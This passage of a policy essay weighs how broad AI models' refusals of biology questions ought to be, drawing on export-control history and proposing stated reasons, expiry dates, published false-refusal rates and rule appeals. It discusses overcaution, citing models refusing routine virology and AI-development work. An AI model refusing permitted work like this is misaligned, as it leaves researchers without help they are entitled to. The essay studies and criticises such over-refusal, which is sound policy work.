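Export controls offer the longest record of what happens when restrictions spread to related topics, but AI classifiers differ from licensing offices in ways that affect how far AI restrictions should reach.

Under export controls, companies waited months for approval to discuss satellites, and such delays made up much of the burden. A classifier decides in moments and at almost no cost, so users whose questions get through lose nothing. Developers can also correct a mistake in weeks, while satellites stayed on the wrong list for more than 15 years. Both differences make it safer to start with a wide boundary. But a company can also widen its rules overnight, without persuading Congress or 40 governments.

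Licensing officers have far more information than a classifier about the people they assess, and they can ask for documents or attach conditions to a licence. A classifier therefore needs a wider margin to provide the same protection. Governments can also prosecute people who break the rules, but when Anthropic banned the platform that served virologists, the operator returned within days under new identities.

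The closest similarity is that other suppliers weaken the restrictions. American satellite rules lost some of their force because buyers could go to Europe, and one company's AI restrictions lose force when another company's model answers the same question. AI developers are in a weaker position than the United States was, because an AI user can change suppliers in seconds, while a satellite customer needs years. *RefusalBench* (2026) compared 19 leading models from three jurisdictions because their refusals of biology questions vary so much. It also notes that developers now compete to refuse fewer harmless requests, but there is no shared evidence for checking their claims about scientific work.

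Governments dealt with rival suppliers by agreeing on common lists. *BioTIER* suggests a similar minimum standard that each developer could adopt independently, so that users could not collect from several models information that no single model would provide. Such a standard would probably have to be narrow. Developers would lose little business by agreeing to refuse help with evading DNA screening, but a company that agreed to refuse all virology would lose customers to developers that did not.

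### Rules for keeping a boundary honest

Nobody knows the right width in advance, so it matters that developers notice when they get it wrong. Outsiders could require them to state reasons for their restrictions, set expiry dates, publish error rates and allow appeals.

An Anthropic help page lists the biology subjects that Fable 5 and 5.1 mostly won't discuss, gives the date of the last change, and calls the restrictions "intentionally broad". The only reason it gives is that these subjects are dual-use, but so much of biology is dual-use that this could justify almost any list. A better reason would be specific enough to test, for example that novices fail at a certain kind of task without help from toxicology. If the details are sensitive, a developer could publish a summary and show the rest to outside reviewers, as participants at the Federation of American Scientists' meeting suggested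 for test results.

Stating a reason for a restriction does little if nobody has to look at it again. Regular reviews help, but they can be slow to change anything. US health officials have had to review the pathogen list every two years since 2002, but they shortened it substantially only after a presidential order in 2010. The 2007 committee on deemed exports wanted a yearly review in which anyone who wished to keep an item restricted had to justify it. An expiry date is stronger because the restriction ends unless someone renews it. For AI, it would make sense to tie the date to the release of rival models, since a restriction prevents less once others offer the same help. But the restriction on a dangerous topic could then lapse through neglect. A developer could avoid that by exempting the core topic and letting only the restrictions on related topics expire.

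Published error rates would show whether a boundary works as intended, but small tests can't support strong claims. If a system wrongly refuses a share *p* of harmless requests, the chance that it refuses none of *n* independent ones is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest *p* that would still give a clean result 5% of the time is roughly 3/*n*. *BioFirewall* (2026) applies this reasoning to a system for screening genetic designs made by AI agents. The system refused none of 288 legitimate research plans, which puts the false refusal rate below about 1.03%. However, the plans follow fixed templates, so they are not really independent, and the developers found and fixed false refusals caused by two phrasings outside the set.

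To show that an error rate is below 0.1%, a developer would need about 3,000 test results with no errors. That is easy with harmless questions but hard with harmful ones, which experts have to write and keep secure. If a model refused all 398 of the *BioTIER* questions it should refuse, that would show only that it misses fewer than about 0.75% of requests like those. It would not show how often users who work hard to get around the safeguards would succeed.

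Developers should publish both rates together, because they can improve either one just by moving the threshold. SecureBio's public tracker already reports how often leading models refuse its dangerous questions and answer its harmless ones, and SecureBio doesn't need the developers' permission to run it. But only the developers know how many real users they turn away. The Register asked Anthropic for that number in June and had received no answer when it published.

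Appeals would reveal cases that no test set includes. Users who can see a restriction can also argue for removing it. When Anthropic agreed to show users its limits on AI development work, Willison (2026) welcomed the change in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* but said it would be much better to drop them.

Appeals against the rules are more practical than appeals against every blocked question, which would be unworkable. A system that wrongly blocks 10,000 questions a day would need a large staff to reconsider them, and attackers would also appeal and learn from the answers. In an appeal against a rule, a society of virologists could submit examples of routine work that a model refuses, and the developer would have to narrow the rule or explain by a fixed date why it won't. Security researchers used this kind of evidence to get the international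 wording on hacking tools changed. Anthropic consulted outside experts before it revised Fable 5's biology rules in August, but it decided when to ask them. A right of appeal would let the experts start the process themselves.
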